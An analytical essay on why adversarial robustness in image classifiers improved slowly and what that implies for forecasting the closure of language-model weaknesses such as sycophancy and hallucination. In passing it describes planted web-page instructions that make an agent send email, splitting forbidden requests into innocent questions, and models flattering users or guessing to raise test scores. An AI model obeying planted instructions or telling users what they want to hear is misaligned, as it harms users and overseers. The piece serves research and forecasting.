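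A forecaster can look for this feature in a field by checking whether published improvements held up when outsiders with a motive to find fault re-tested them. If most of the gains survived, researchers in that field at least know how much progress they have made.

### Weak return to scale

Many weaknesses of AI systems have shrunk as developers trained larger models on more data. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps image models. They tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against six kinds of alteration, including colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the picture, and artistic renderings of the same object. They recorded the attack success rate, which is the share of a model's correctly labelled pictures that it gets wrong after the alteration.

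Attack success rates were on average 3.2 percentage points lower for models trained on ten times more data, and 13.4 points lower for models with ten times more weights. Larger models also tend to be trained on more data, so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the two effects together. Ten times more data then accounted for only 0.46 points, and ten times more weights for 12.5. By this fit, reducing a model's attack success rate from 30% to 15% would take about 16 times more weights, or more than 10<sup>32</sup> times more images if only the data increased. The quality of the data seems to matter much more than the amount. The best model in the study was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and slightly outperformed models trained on 155 times as many.

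The return to data is weak, but the return to model size is good, at 12.5 points for each tenfold increase. However, the study's alterations were easy to see and weren't tuned to the model under test. When Bartoldson and colleagues used attacks tuned to each CIFAR-10 classifier, robustness levelled off however large the model became. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different pictures and measures, but it suggests that larger models cope better with alterations that aren't tuned to them, while an attacker who searches for the remaining errors can still find them.

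Theorists have tried to explain why robustness needs so much data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) considers two classes of points, each forming a round cloud about its own centre. In the paper's setting, a learner can tell the classes apart with at least 99% accuracy after seeing a single example. To do so under attack, it needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of $d$, the number of values in each input. Leaving constants aside, that is about 55 times as many for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 450 times as many for a photograph with 200,000 values. No learning method can avoid this requirement, because a smaller sample doesn't contain enough information.

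The need for extra examples depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all either −1 or +1, much like the almost purely black and white pixels of scanned handwritten digits. For these inputs, rounding each value to the nearer extreme removes the need for extra examples. This helps to explain why researchers had reached about 90% robust accuracy on handwritten digits by 2018, when the best result on CIFAR-10 was 47%. The CIFAR-10 model had learned to resist attacks on nearly all its training images but often failed to resist them on new ones. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset might be too small. They were at least partly right, since later records came from adding real and artificial images, but even 50 million artificial images left a wide gap.

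A second theorem concerns the size of the model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models that fit their training examples very closely, including some of the random noise in the labels. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, any such model $f$ obeys

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is again the number of values in each input, and $p$ is the number of weights. $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the steepest rate at which the model's output can change as its input changes, and $\gtrsim$ means "at least, apart from constants and slowly growing factors". A steep model is fragile because a small change to the input can change its answer a lot. If each input has 100 values and the model has one weight per example, the minimum steepness is about 10. With 100 weights per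 example, it drops to about 1.

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet classifier would need at least 10 billion to 100 billion weights. The robustly trained networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion, which raised the hope that network size was the only obstacle to a robust classifier. The best ImageNet model of early 2025 still had only about 1 billion weights.

Bubeck and Sellke themselves call this use of the theorem highly speculative. They had to guess how many of the 200,000 values in a photograph matter, and the theorem limits attacks in a different way from the experiments. Developers may also avoid the requirement by stopping training before the model starts to fit noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the special conditions on the data and concludes that a number of weights proportional to $n$, without the factor of $d$, may be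 enough.

More importantly, the theorem gives only a minimum size, so a huge model can still be steep. Even a model that is smooth around its training pictures can fail on new ones. Bubeck and Sellke described the link between smoothness and robustness on new data as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) has since proved part of this link: a smooth model that fits noise must do worse under attack on new data than on its training data. This is a reason to avoid fitting noise, but it does not identify a size at which models become robust. None of these theorems shows that robust image classification is impossible, and human eyesight is fairly good evidence that it is possible.

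The relevant evidence for another gap is a graph of failures against computing power. The graph shows whether each tenfold increase in computing power still removes a steady fraction of the remaining failures, or whether the curve is flattening above the required threshold.

### Cost to ordinary performance

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The classifier has to choose between two classes using one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many faint ones, say 10,000. Each faint clue is almost useless alone, but their average is right more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on the average.

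Suppose each faint clue has a mean of 0.03 toward the correct class and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 turns that mean into −0.03, so the average points to the wrong class. The strong clue is always −1 or +1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. The attack cuts the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the faint clues from more than 99% to less than 1%, while a classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

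Tsipras and colleagues proved that nothing can do much better than these two options. If a classifier makes errors on a share $\delta$ of ordinary cases, and the strong clue is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, the fraction equals 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%.

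The factor of 19 arises because a classifier cannot distinguish between two kinds of cases in which the strong clue and the faint clues disagree. The strong clue is usually right after an attack, but it is wrong, and the faint clues right, in 5% of ordinary cases. A classifier that always follows the strong clue is therefore right in 95% of attacked cases and wrong in 5% of ordinary ones, and 95 divided by 5 is 19.

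Tsipras and colleagues proved that such a conflict can exist, even with unlimited data, by building a task with no clue that is both strong and perfectly reliable. Photographs of frogs may well contain such clues, since people recognise frogs accurately even when the pixels change slightly, so the theorem does not prove that the conflict exists in photographs.

Whether or not the conflict is inevitable, developers have so far had to give up some accuracy to gain robustness. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. The table gives the robust models' average shortfall in accuracy, in percentage points, first against the best ordinary model of any kind and then, where a published figure exists, against an ordinary model with the same architecture.

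| Pictures and attack limit | Robust models | Behind best ordinary model | Behind same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, weaker limit on total change | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is fairer because it removes the advantage of newer designs, but it is based on only 9 models for the weaker CIFAR-10 limit and 10 for CIFAR-100. Both columns include many old or unsuccessful defences. The gap has also narrowed over time. The average robust ImageNet model was 25 points behind the best ordinary model of its year in 2019, and less than 14 points behind by 2024.

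FAR.AI calls this loss of ordinary accuracy a "robustness tax", and it gives companies a good reason not to use robust models. A firm that labels a million ordinary pictures a day would make about 80,000 more mistakes a day with a classifier that is 8 percentage points less accurate, to protect against attacks it may never face. But the researchers competing on RobustBench accepted lower ordinary accuracy, and their progress still stalled. Their records rose together between 2017 and 2024, from 44% to 74% for robust accuracy and from 87% to 94% for ordinary accuracy.

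The sign that another gap has this feature would be that the systems that score best on the disputed measure are worse at what customers pay for, and stay worse as methods improve.

### Unclear standard of success

Researchers working on the robustness of image models had an unusually clear goal. Rando and colleagues argue that researchers now trying to secure language models lack this advantage, and that their problem is harder to define, solve and evaluate.

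It is harder to define because nobody has a precise test for a harmful answer. Even people have trouble judging whether instructions for something dangerous would work. There is also no agreed list of what the attacker may do. If any input that leads to harmful text counts as an attack, then asking the model to repeat a harmful passage counts too, even though it reveals no new weakness.

A solution is harder to find for text than for images because developers can no longer search automatically for the worst case. An attacker can slightly raise or lower any brightness value in a picture and watch the effect, but words can't be adjusted by small amounts in this way. People still find better attacks than programs do, so developers are left to train against known attacks.

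Defences are also hard to evaluate. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. A defence with a filter that resembles the judge can get an almost perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would also score well, though it would be useless. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a result may be impossible to reproduce a few months later.

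These difficulties are less severe when an attack's success is easy to check. For example, if an attacker plants instructions in a web page to make an agent send an email, anyone can check whether the agent sent it. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this but note that a convincing test needs a realistic working environment, which is expensive to build.

Rando and colleagues also discuss four objections to their pessimism. One is that the work looks harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. They accept that real threats deserve study, but reply that a field that cannot make progress on small, well-defined problems is unlikely to make progress on large, vague ones. This is reasonable, though a toy problem can be harder than the real one if it gives the attacker powers that real attackers lack.

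Another objection is that language models should be easier to secure than classifiers, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain content, whereas a classifier must recognise guacamole without ever mistaking a cat for it. But an attacker can split a forbidden request into several innocent questions, which makes it hard to define what the chatbot must avoid and harder to check that it does. When an audience member asked Carlini whether text would be easier to defend than images, he thought it might be, because text offers far fewer possible inputs, but he doubted that anyone would be able to tell whether a defence had worked.

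Some companies hope to make failures rare enough by surrounding the model with filters and other safeguards, and by keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users but worry that it also prevents outsiders from testing the system properly. The last objection is that newer models are already harder to attack. The researchers reply that this may be true of the average attempt, but that the worst case has barely improved. The 2026 contest results fit this reply quite well, since the best model resisted 99.5% of attempts but attackers still got through every model.

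A practical check is to show the same outputs to several competent judges who do not know which system produced them. If the judges often disagree about which outputs are failures, researchers will also disagree about whether the gap has closed.

### Weak commercial demand

A much simpler explanation for the slow progress is that hardly anyone needed a solution. Few companies lost money because of images altered to fool their models, and most would have lost money by adopting the defences, which made models less accurate. On this view, the slow progress on robustness is weak evidence about hallucination or unreliable agents, because companies have strong reasons to fix those.

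Less effort went into adversarial robustness than the number of papers suggests. Researchers wrote about two and a half papers a day on the problem for ten years, and FAR.AI describes robustness as a field that has had a lot of attention and made only modest progress. But many of the papers proposed defences that did not work, and others built on those defences. Academic researchers also cannot spend as much as a large company, and even the record CIFAR-10 models took a tiny fraction of the computation that goes into a leading language model.

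If Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law is roughly right, spending more on the existing methods would not have been enough. But the money might have paid for better methods instead, and no scaling law can rule that out.

Companies want language-model agents that ignore planted instructions, and they sponsor contests to find weaknesses. So far they have made successful attacks much rarer but have not stopped them. This counts against the idea that adversarial robustness went unsolved only because there was too little demand for it. The evidence is limited, however, because it covers only a few years and comes from a problem where success is less clearly defined and attackers have more options than they did with images.

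A forecaster studying another field should find out who would pay for partial progress. If halving the failures would win customers within a year, developers will keep working on the problem even when a complete solution is far away.

### Which features caused the delay?

Any ranking of the seven features as causes involves judgement, because they overlap and nobody can rerun the last decade with one of them removed. The strongest candidate is the goal of performing well in the worst case. Image classifiers became excellent on average while remaining easy to fool, and so did KataGo, even though Go has a perfectly clear standard of success and KataGo's designers wanted robustness.

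Weak returns to scale also seem to have slowed progress, because scaling is the remedy developers usually rely on. These weak returns are probably related to the worst-case target. Larger models coped much better with the fixed alterations that Zimmerli and colleagues used, and the returns seem to shrink only when an attacker searches for the remaining errors. Scaling could therefore work well on a gap with an average-case target, even if it did not work well on robustness.

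Attackers who adapt to defenses did not make the image problem itself harder, but they do seem to be a real cause of the continuing trouble with language models, where they can keep inventing new approaches. Unreliable tests wasted years of individual researchers' time, but progress slowed after the tests improved, so their unreliability was at most a contributing cause.

Robust models performed worse on ordinary inputs, which discouraged companies from adopting them more than it prevented researchers from developing them. Image classification had one of the clearest standards of success in the field, so an unclear standard cannot explain the delay there, although it may well prolong the search for secure language models. The evidence is thinnest for weak commercial demand. It probably lengthened the delay, but the experience with language models so far gives little reason to think that it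 was the main cause.

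## How quickly have other AI weaknesses closed?

Many weaknesses of language models have faded much faster than the adversarial weakness of image classifiers. When two Stanford researchers re-tested fifty widely cited findings about language models in 2026, 44% had largely disappeared from newer models and another 34% had weakened. Forecasters have also underestimated progress several times, especially in mathematics. But people who count these successes often use a looser standard than robustness researchers, and some weaknesses have barely improved even in ordinary use, where nobody is attacking the models.

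### Fifty findings, tested again

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) chose findings on subjects including reasoning, long documents, cultural bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They repeated each experiment on 20 models, large and small, that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

They expressed the effect in newer models as a fraction of the effect in the original paper, so 1 means the effect is as strong as before and 0 means it is gone. They then fitted a trend line by release date and read off its value for 30 September 2026. If that value was 0.2 or below, they called the finding expired. Otherwise they classed it as weakened, persisting or strengthened.

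Suppose a paper from March 2025 reported that models drop correct answers when a user objects, and the trend line falls steadily from 0.6 for models released in July 2024 to 0.1 for those released in September 2026. The finding expires when the line crosses 0.2 in late March 2026, about a year after the paper.

| Verdict | Findings | What the group contains |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, errors in unusual number bases, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing references, dropping correct answers under challenge |
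| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Failing to reverse a learned fact, failing to combine two facts, losing track of instructions over several messages, social biases, invented software packages, hallucination in specialist fields, misuse prompts and planted instructions |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring one's own output when judging, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

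Most of the findings that no longer hold concern failures of ability, including five of the nine about reasoning. Those that still hold mostly concern taste and judgement. This may be because developers can check whether a model has counted letters correctly, and train it until it does, but have no set of correct answers for whether its praise is fair. The lack of a clear standard of success could therefore be an obstacle to fixing failures of taste and judgement, although it cannot explain the delay in image classification.

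Progress on sycophancy has been mixed. Newer models mostly keep a correct answer when a user challenges it, but they tailor their praise to the user's preferences more than older models did. A forecast about sycophancy as a whole would therefore be hard to score.

### A looser standard than robustness

A finding can expire before the weakness it describes is fixed. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of its citations were fake. If the effect is measured by that percentage, the finding would expire when the rate fell to 11%, which would still be too high for a law firm. Queen and Zou report that recent models rarely invent citations, though some still do. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their results as showing the leading models at or close to zero.

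Hallucination also remains a problem after models that hallucinate less are released, because people keep using old models and old text. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that scientific papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist.

By Queen and Zou's rule, adversarial robustness would count as a weakened and very nearly expired problem, despite its reputation for being stubborn. On CIFAR-10, an attack lowers an undefended classifier's accuracy by 94.78 percentage points. It lowers the 2025 record holder's accuracy by only 20.79 points, or 22% of the original effect.

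The calculation makes progress on robustness look better than it is, because it uses one specially trained research model, and even this much progress took twelve years. Still, some of the contrast between robustness and other weaknesses comes from the standard people apply. Robustness researchers compare their models with people, or with perfection, while Queen and Zou compare new models with old ones.

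Their verdicts also describe a trend across models. A finding can count as expired while the effect remains strong in a few models, so a company using a small or unusual model cannot rely on the verdict.

### How long the findings lasted

According to Gubailovsky's *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study, the original papers appeared between late 2022 and late 2025. The expired findings held for about 16 months on average. Models stopped reasoning at excessive length about simple arithmetic a month and a half after researchers described the problem, while a stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

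Queen and Zou state that most of the claims had either expired or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication. Fewer than half have expired, and those that did typically took over a year, so Turner's summary that most are no longer true after a few months is too strong.

The 16-month average also leaves out every finding that has not expired, so it can understate how long findings last. If one of five findings disappears after 12 months, another after 20, and the other three are still present after 30, the two that disappeared lasted 16 months on average, but the average for all five is at least 24 months. An AI-made chart in Gubailovsky's article is a better guide to the whole group. It shows that about 60% of the described faults were still noticeable two years after publication. If that is right, a typical finding lasts more than two years.

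Lifetimes look even shorter when counted from publication, because researchers often publish results about models that are already old. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications, mostly journal articles, that compared language models. The median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. The share of publications that tested models at least a year old rose from 15.8% in 2023 to 68.7% in 2026. Turner cites a journal article from April 2026 which reported that doctoral students outperform generative AI on long-answer questions, based on tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

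With the median delay, if a finding expires 16 months after publication, the weakness has lasted about 32 months from the model's release. The delay is probably shorter for Queen and Zou's findings if many of them first appeared as preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal. Preprints from 2024 tested models with a median age of 226 days, which would bring the lifetime to about two years, still well beyond the published "shelf life" of 16 months.

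### Where adversarial prompts fall

Queen and Zou class susceptibility to misuse prompts and planted instructions as weakened, which puts it in the middle of their list, ahead of the eleven findings that persisted or grew stronger. Language models' adversarial weakness is therefore less fixed than one might expect from the history of image classifiers, but it is disappearing more slowly than letter-counting errors.

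The verdict probably makes the models look safer than they are. Gubailovsky says the researchers gave newer models the same requests as in the original papers. This is a fair test of letter counting, because the task doesn't change as models improve. For adversarial prompts, it mostly measures resistance to attacks that developers have had a year or more to study. Real attackers switch to new ones, as the 2026 contestants did.

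Older evidence is less encouraging, even for attacks that do not adapt. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu et al.) tested successive versions of GPT-3.5, Llama and Qwen on misleading inputs generated with other models, and found no significant improvement in robustness between upgrades. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted misuse prompts better than the versions released around it but did worst on misclassification and hallucination. The Llama 3 models did much worse than earlier Llama models on every task. All the models tested are now several generations old. The two studies could both be right if most of the improvement came after 2024, when developers began to work much harder on security.

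### The forecasting contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, chose four benchmarks and paid professional forecasters to predict the best score on each over the next four years. Because he chose the benchmarks in advance, he could not pick ones whose results favoured one side. MATH contains competition problems for secondary-school students, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can name what people are doing in short videos. The fourth benchmark tests whether a model can still classify images from the CIFAR-10 dataset after they have been altered to fool it.

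The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, which they had not expected until about 2025. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had assigned very low probabilities to results that high on either benchmark. The score on the video benchmark was somewhat higher than the 73.0% they predicted.

Adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecasts. The record accuracy under attack was about 66% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to reach 70.4% by the following June, but it was still below 67%.

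Others also expected slow progress on MATH. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the 2026 score, and they gave only about a one in four chance that it would be above 50.3%. Steinhardt himself thought the contest's forecasts for MATH were aggressive. When his group first released the benchmark, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model.

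The contest results are weak evidence that capabilities advance faster than expected while robustness lags behind. Even if the forecasters had been unbiased, so that each benchmark had an even chance of falling short, there would have been a 94% chance that at least one of four independent benchmarks fell short. The shortfall on CIFAR-10 was about 4 points, within the range the forecasters considered plausible, while the MATH forecast was too low by nearly 38 points.

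One such result should change a forecaster's mind only a little. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that robustness is unusually slow to improve. The chance of a shortfall might be 80% if it is and 50% if it isn't, so seeing the shortfall raises the forecaster's probability to 62%. Scores generally beat expectations that year, however, so an ordinary benchmark may have had only a 25% chance of falling short. In that case the probability rises to 76%, which is a real change but still rests on a single year's result for a single benchmark.

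Chance also affects the successes. The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day the question closed, and the forecasters would have looked much more accurate if it had closed one day earlier. Their platform also limited how wide a range they could give on some questions, which made some results seem more surprising than they otherwise would have.

Robust accuracy did not pass the 70.4% forecast for 2022 until 2023, and by 2025 the record was still below 75%. These results from after the contest's first deadline are better evidence of slow progress than the first year's miss, because they cover a longer period.

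### Faster than expected, but not always

By 2025, forecasters had learned to expect rapid progress. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best benchmark scores would be at the end of that year. Most were early in their careers and expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2040. The table compares their median forecasts with the results.

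| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional security puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but a new OpenAI model raised the best score to 24% while the survey was open, which gave some respondents a large hint. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some forecasters had not looked at existing trends, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

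Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified by 7 points. The shortfall was larger than the one on CIFAR-10 in 2022, even though software repair involves no attacker and is among the abilities AI companies most want to improve. One disappointing year is not enough evidence to call it a fundamental barrier.

Progress was even faster on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of its hardest problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, September 2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores could no longer distinguish between the best models.

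Image robustness has had no comparable jump. Its largest gain between successive records since 2017 was about 15 points and took two years. Tier 4 also shows that a very low score does not necessarily mean a solution is far off. A model that lacks one necessary skill may fail on nearly every problem, then solve many of them soon after acquiring it.

### Slow progress without an attacker

Some weaknesses have been slow to close even though they share few of the features that made robustness difficult. Philippe Laban and colleagues compared how models perform when a user gives all the details of a task at once and when the same details arrive over several messages. For example, a traveller might ask for a hotel in Lisbon, then mention a budget, then add that the room must be wheelchair accessible. A good assistant should reach the same answer either way.

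In Laban and colleagues' original tests, spreading a task's details over several messages cut performance by 39%. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that newer models still lose up to 33%. That is a relative effect of 0.85 on Queen and Zou's scale (33% divided by 39%). Laban suspects that the losses may be even larger in real conversations.

Nobody is trying to trick these models, the score is an average over ordinary tasks, and companies have good reason to want an assistant that can follow a conversation. Progress can therefore be slow even without an opponent or a worst-case target. The models did better in Python programming, where some lost only 10 to 20%. Developers train models heavily on programming, so the overall loss might also shrink quickly once they put similar effort into conversation.

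Driverless cars took longer and needed enormous investment. In 2007 six vehicles completed a 60-mile course through a mock town, with other traffic, in a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Waymo, formerly Google's driverless-car project, did not open rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. By 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in several large American cities, still within limited areas.

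Ordinary driving proved achievable early in the development of self-driving cars, and most of the remaining work concerned rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress in the road. Unlike adversarial attacks, these events aren't designed to make the car fail, but a car meets so many situations that even very rare failures matter. The standard is therefore stricter than good average performance but less strict than almost no failures on any input. Whether the gap has closed depends on the threshold. The cars can run a taxi service in Phoenix, but in 2025 they could not replace a human driver on every road in all weather.

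### How lists of gaps mislead

Some biases in any sample of past weaknesses make progress look faster than it was. Developers pay most attention to well-known failures. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson says that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". Queen and Zou selected widely cited findings, so their list probably contains more faults that somebody set out to fix than a random list would. This bias matters little when comparing the list with hallucination, long tasks or continual learning, because all three are at least as well known as anything on it.

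A published prompt can also end up in a model's training data. Many people have written that "strawberry" contains three r's, so a model could learn the answer without learning to count. Counting the s's in "possessiveness" is a better test because far fewer people have written about it. Re-tests that use the original questions should therefore add new ones of the same difficulty.

Some effects may have shrunk even though the models did not improve. Researchers tend to publish unusually striking failures, and others cite the most striking of these. A different model would often show a smaller effect even if it were no better overall, just as the children of very tall parents are usually a little shorter than their parents.

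Benchmark scores can also rise before the ability behind them becomes general. Epoch AI notes that some people at AI companies have the job of raising scores on SWE-bench Verified. RE-Bench tasks are cleaner than real research, which involves huge codebases and many jobs at once, so a model that matches experts on the benchmark can't necessarily replace them. Patel's complaint that models become impressive faster than they become useful fits this pattern. But customers evidently found more use for the models than even the survey's enthusiastic forecasters had predicted. The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

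People soon forget solved problems but keep citing open ones when they discuss what AI cannot do, which makes AI weaknesses seem more persistent than they are. Suppose researchers had identified 100 weaknesses in 2016 and each had a 30% chance of closing in any year. About three would still be open in 2026 by chance alone. Someone looking for a deep barrier might invent a theory to explain those three, because each would have ten years of failed attempts behind it. The age of the robustness problem is therefore weak evidence of a deep barrier, but Bartoldson and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they measured diminishing returns directly.

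The breadth of a weakness also affects how quickly it closes. Most of Queen and Zou's findings are narrow, such as one kind of arithmetic error, whereas the gaps now in dispute each combine many separate failures. Hallucination, for example, includes both invented references, which are among their expired findings, and errors in specialist fields, which are among the weakened ones. A broad gap closes only when all of its parts have closed. If 40% of narrow faults disappear within two years, and a broad gap consists of five independent ones, the chance that all five disappear in that time is only about 1%. In practice the faults are not independent, because a better model usually improves on several at once, so the true chance is higher, but it would reach 40% only if all five always disappeared together.

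## Does hallucination resemble adversarial robustness?

Hallucination on ordinary questions only partly resembles adversarial robustness, because nobody is searching for a question that will make the model fail, and a model can decline to answer when it lacks the answer. On one difficult test of factual knowledge, Google's leading model answered about 41% of questions wrongly in November 2025, and a newer Google model answered less than 8% wrongly ten months later, mostly by declining to answer. Some of the most accurate models from other companies still guess more often than not when they lack the answer. The resemblance is much closer when somebody is trying to make a model produce a false statement.

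### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text, would produce false statements even if all the text were true. A model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that has never seen someone's date of birth can only produce a plausible date. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

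To show that the problem is general, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the seemingly easier job of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A model can take this test without further training, because it already gives a probability to every statement it might write. It accepts a statement if that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

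$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test items it misjudges, and $|V|$ is the number of plausible statements that are true. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and under its training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after pretraining.

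The factor of 2 arises because falsehoods make up only half of the test. Suppose the model accepts 10% of all falsehoods. Each of these has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model writes, but accepting them adds only 5 percentage points to the test error. The model can also err by rejecting true statements, which means it gives them too little probability. If its probabilities match the training text overall, most of the missing probability must have gone to falsehoods.

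Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is about 0.3%. If a model misjudges 10% of the test items and $\delta$ is negligible, at least 19.7% of the birthdays it writes will be false.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already found a simpler bound in 2024 for facts without a pattern. After pretraining, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. Their argument uses the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical rule. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. The rule estimates that about 200 of the next 1,000 mentions would concern people whose birthdays had not appeared before. A model that imitates the text well will write about such people at roughly the same rate, but it can't get their birthdays right except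 by chance.

This also helps explain invented references, since the title and year of an obscure article are facts of the same kind. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title, and none gave the correct title or year.

Hallucinations also have causes other than rare facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1, and finding it requires only applying a regular rule to the word in the question. Errors of this type have quickly become less common, as Queen and Zou's survey found for letter counting.

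### What the inevitability results prove

These bounds apply to models that imitate their training text closely, which a useful model doesn't have to do. They therefore don't prove that language models will always hallucinate, though people sometimes cite them as proof. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Neither does a model that only repeats passages from an error-free text. Both imitate human writing poorly, and the first is useless, but they show that the bounds don't apply to all language models.

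Another well-known result comes from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli. They imagine a numbered list of models and a matching list of questions, and build an artificial world in which the correct answer to each question differs from the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model on the list is then wrong about something, and a refinement of the argument makes each of them wrong infinitely often. The proof is sound, but its definition of hallucination includes any output other than the correct answer, even "I don't know". It therefore shows that no model can answer every possible question correctly, but not that a model has to state falsehoods.

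A third group of results is closer to practice. Kalai and colleagues describe work by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and others showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A developer can therefore avoid the falsehoods, but only if the model leaves some questions unanswered.

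Image classifiers can't avoid errors as easily by declining to answer. A developer could tell a classifier to decline whenever its confidence is low, but the attack on Carlini's cat photograph made the classifier both wrong and more confident. On an ordinary factual question, nobody is raising the model's confidence in a false answer, and there are often signs that the model doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answer was right, and others in which researchers detected hallucinations by asking related questions and looking for inconsistent answers. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave would have been an obvious sign of hallucination.

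### Why models keep guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it useful and often to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think hallucination persists mainly because of how researchers score their tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. This rewards guessing, just as an exam marked the same way teaches students to answer every question.

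Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions, and its best guess on each of the others has a 10% chance of being right. If it responds "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. Guessing raises its score to about 64, so a leaderboard will rank the guessing version higher even though it gives about 36 false answers.

The proposed remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. If the test sets a confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $c$ can then expect to score

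$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

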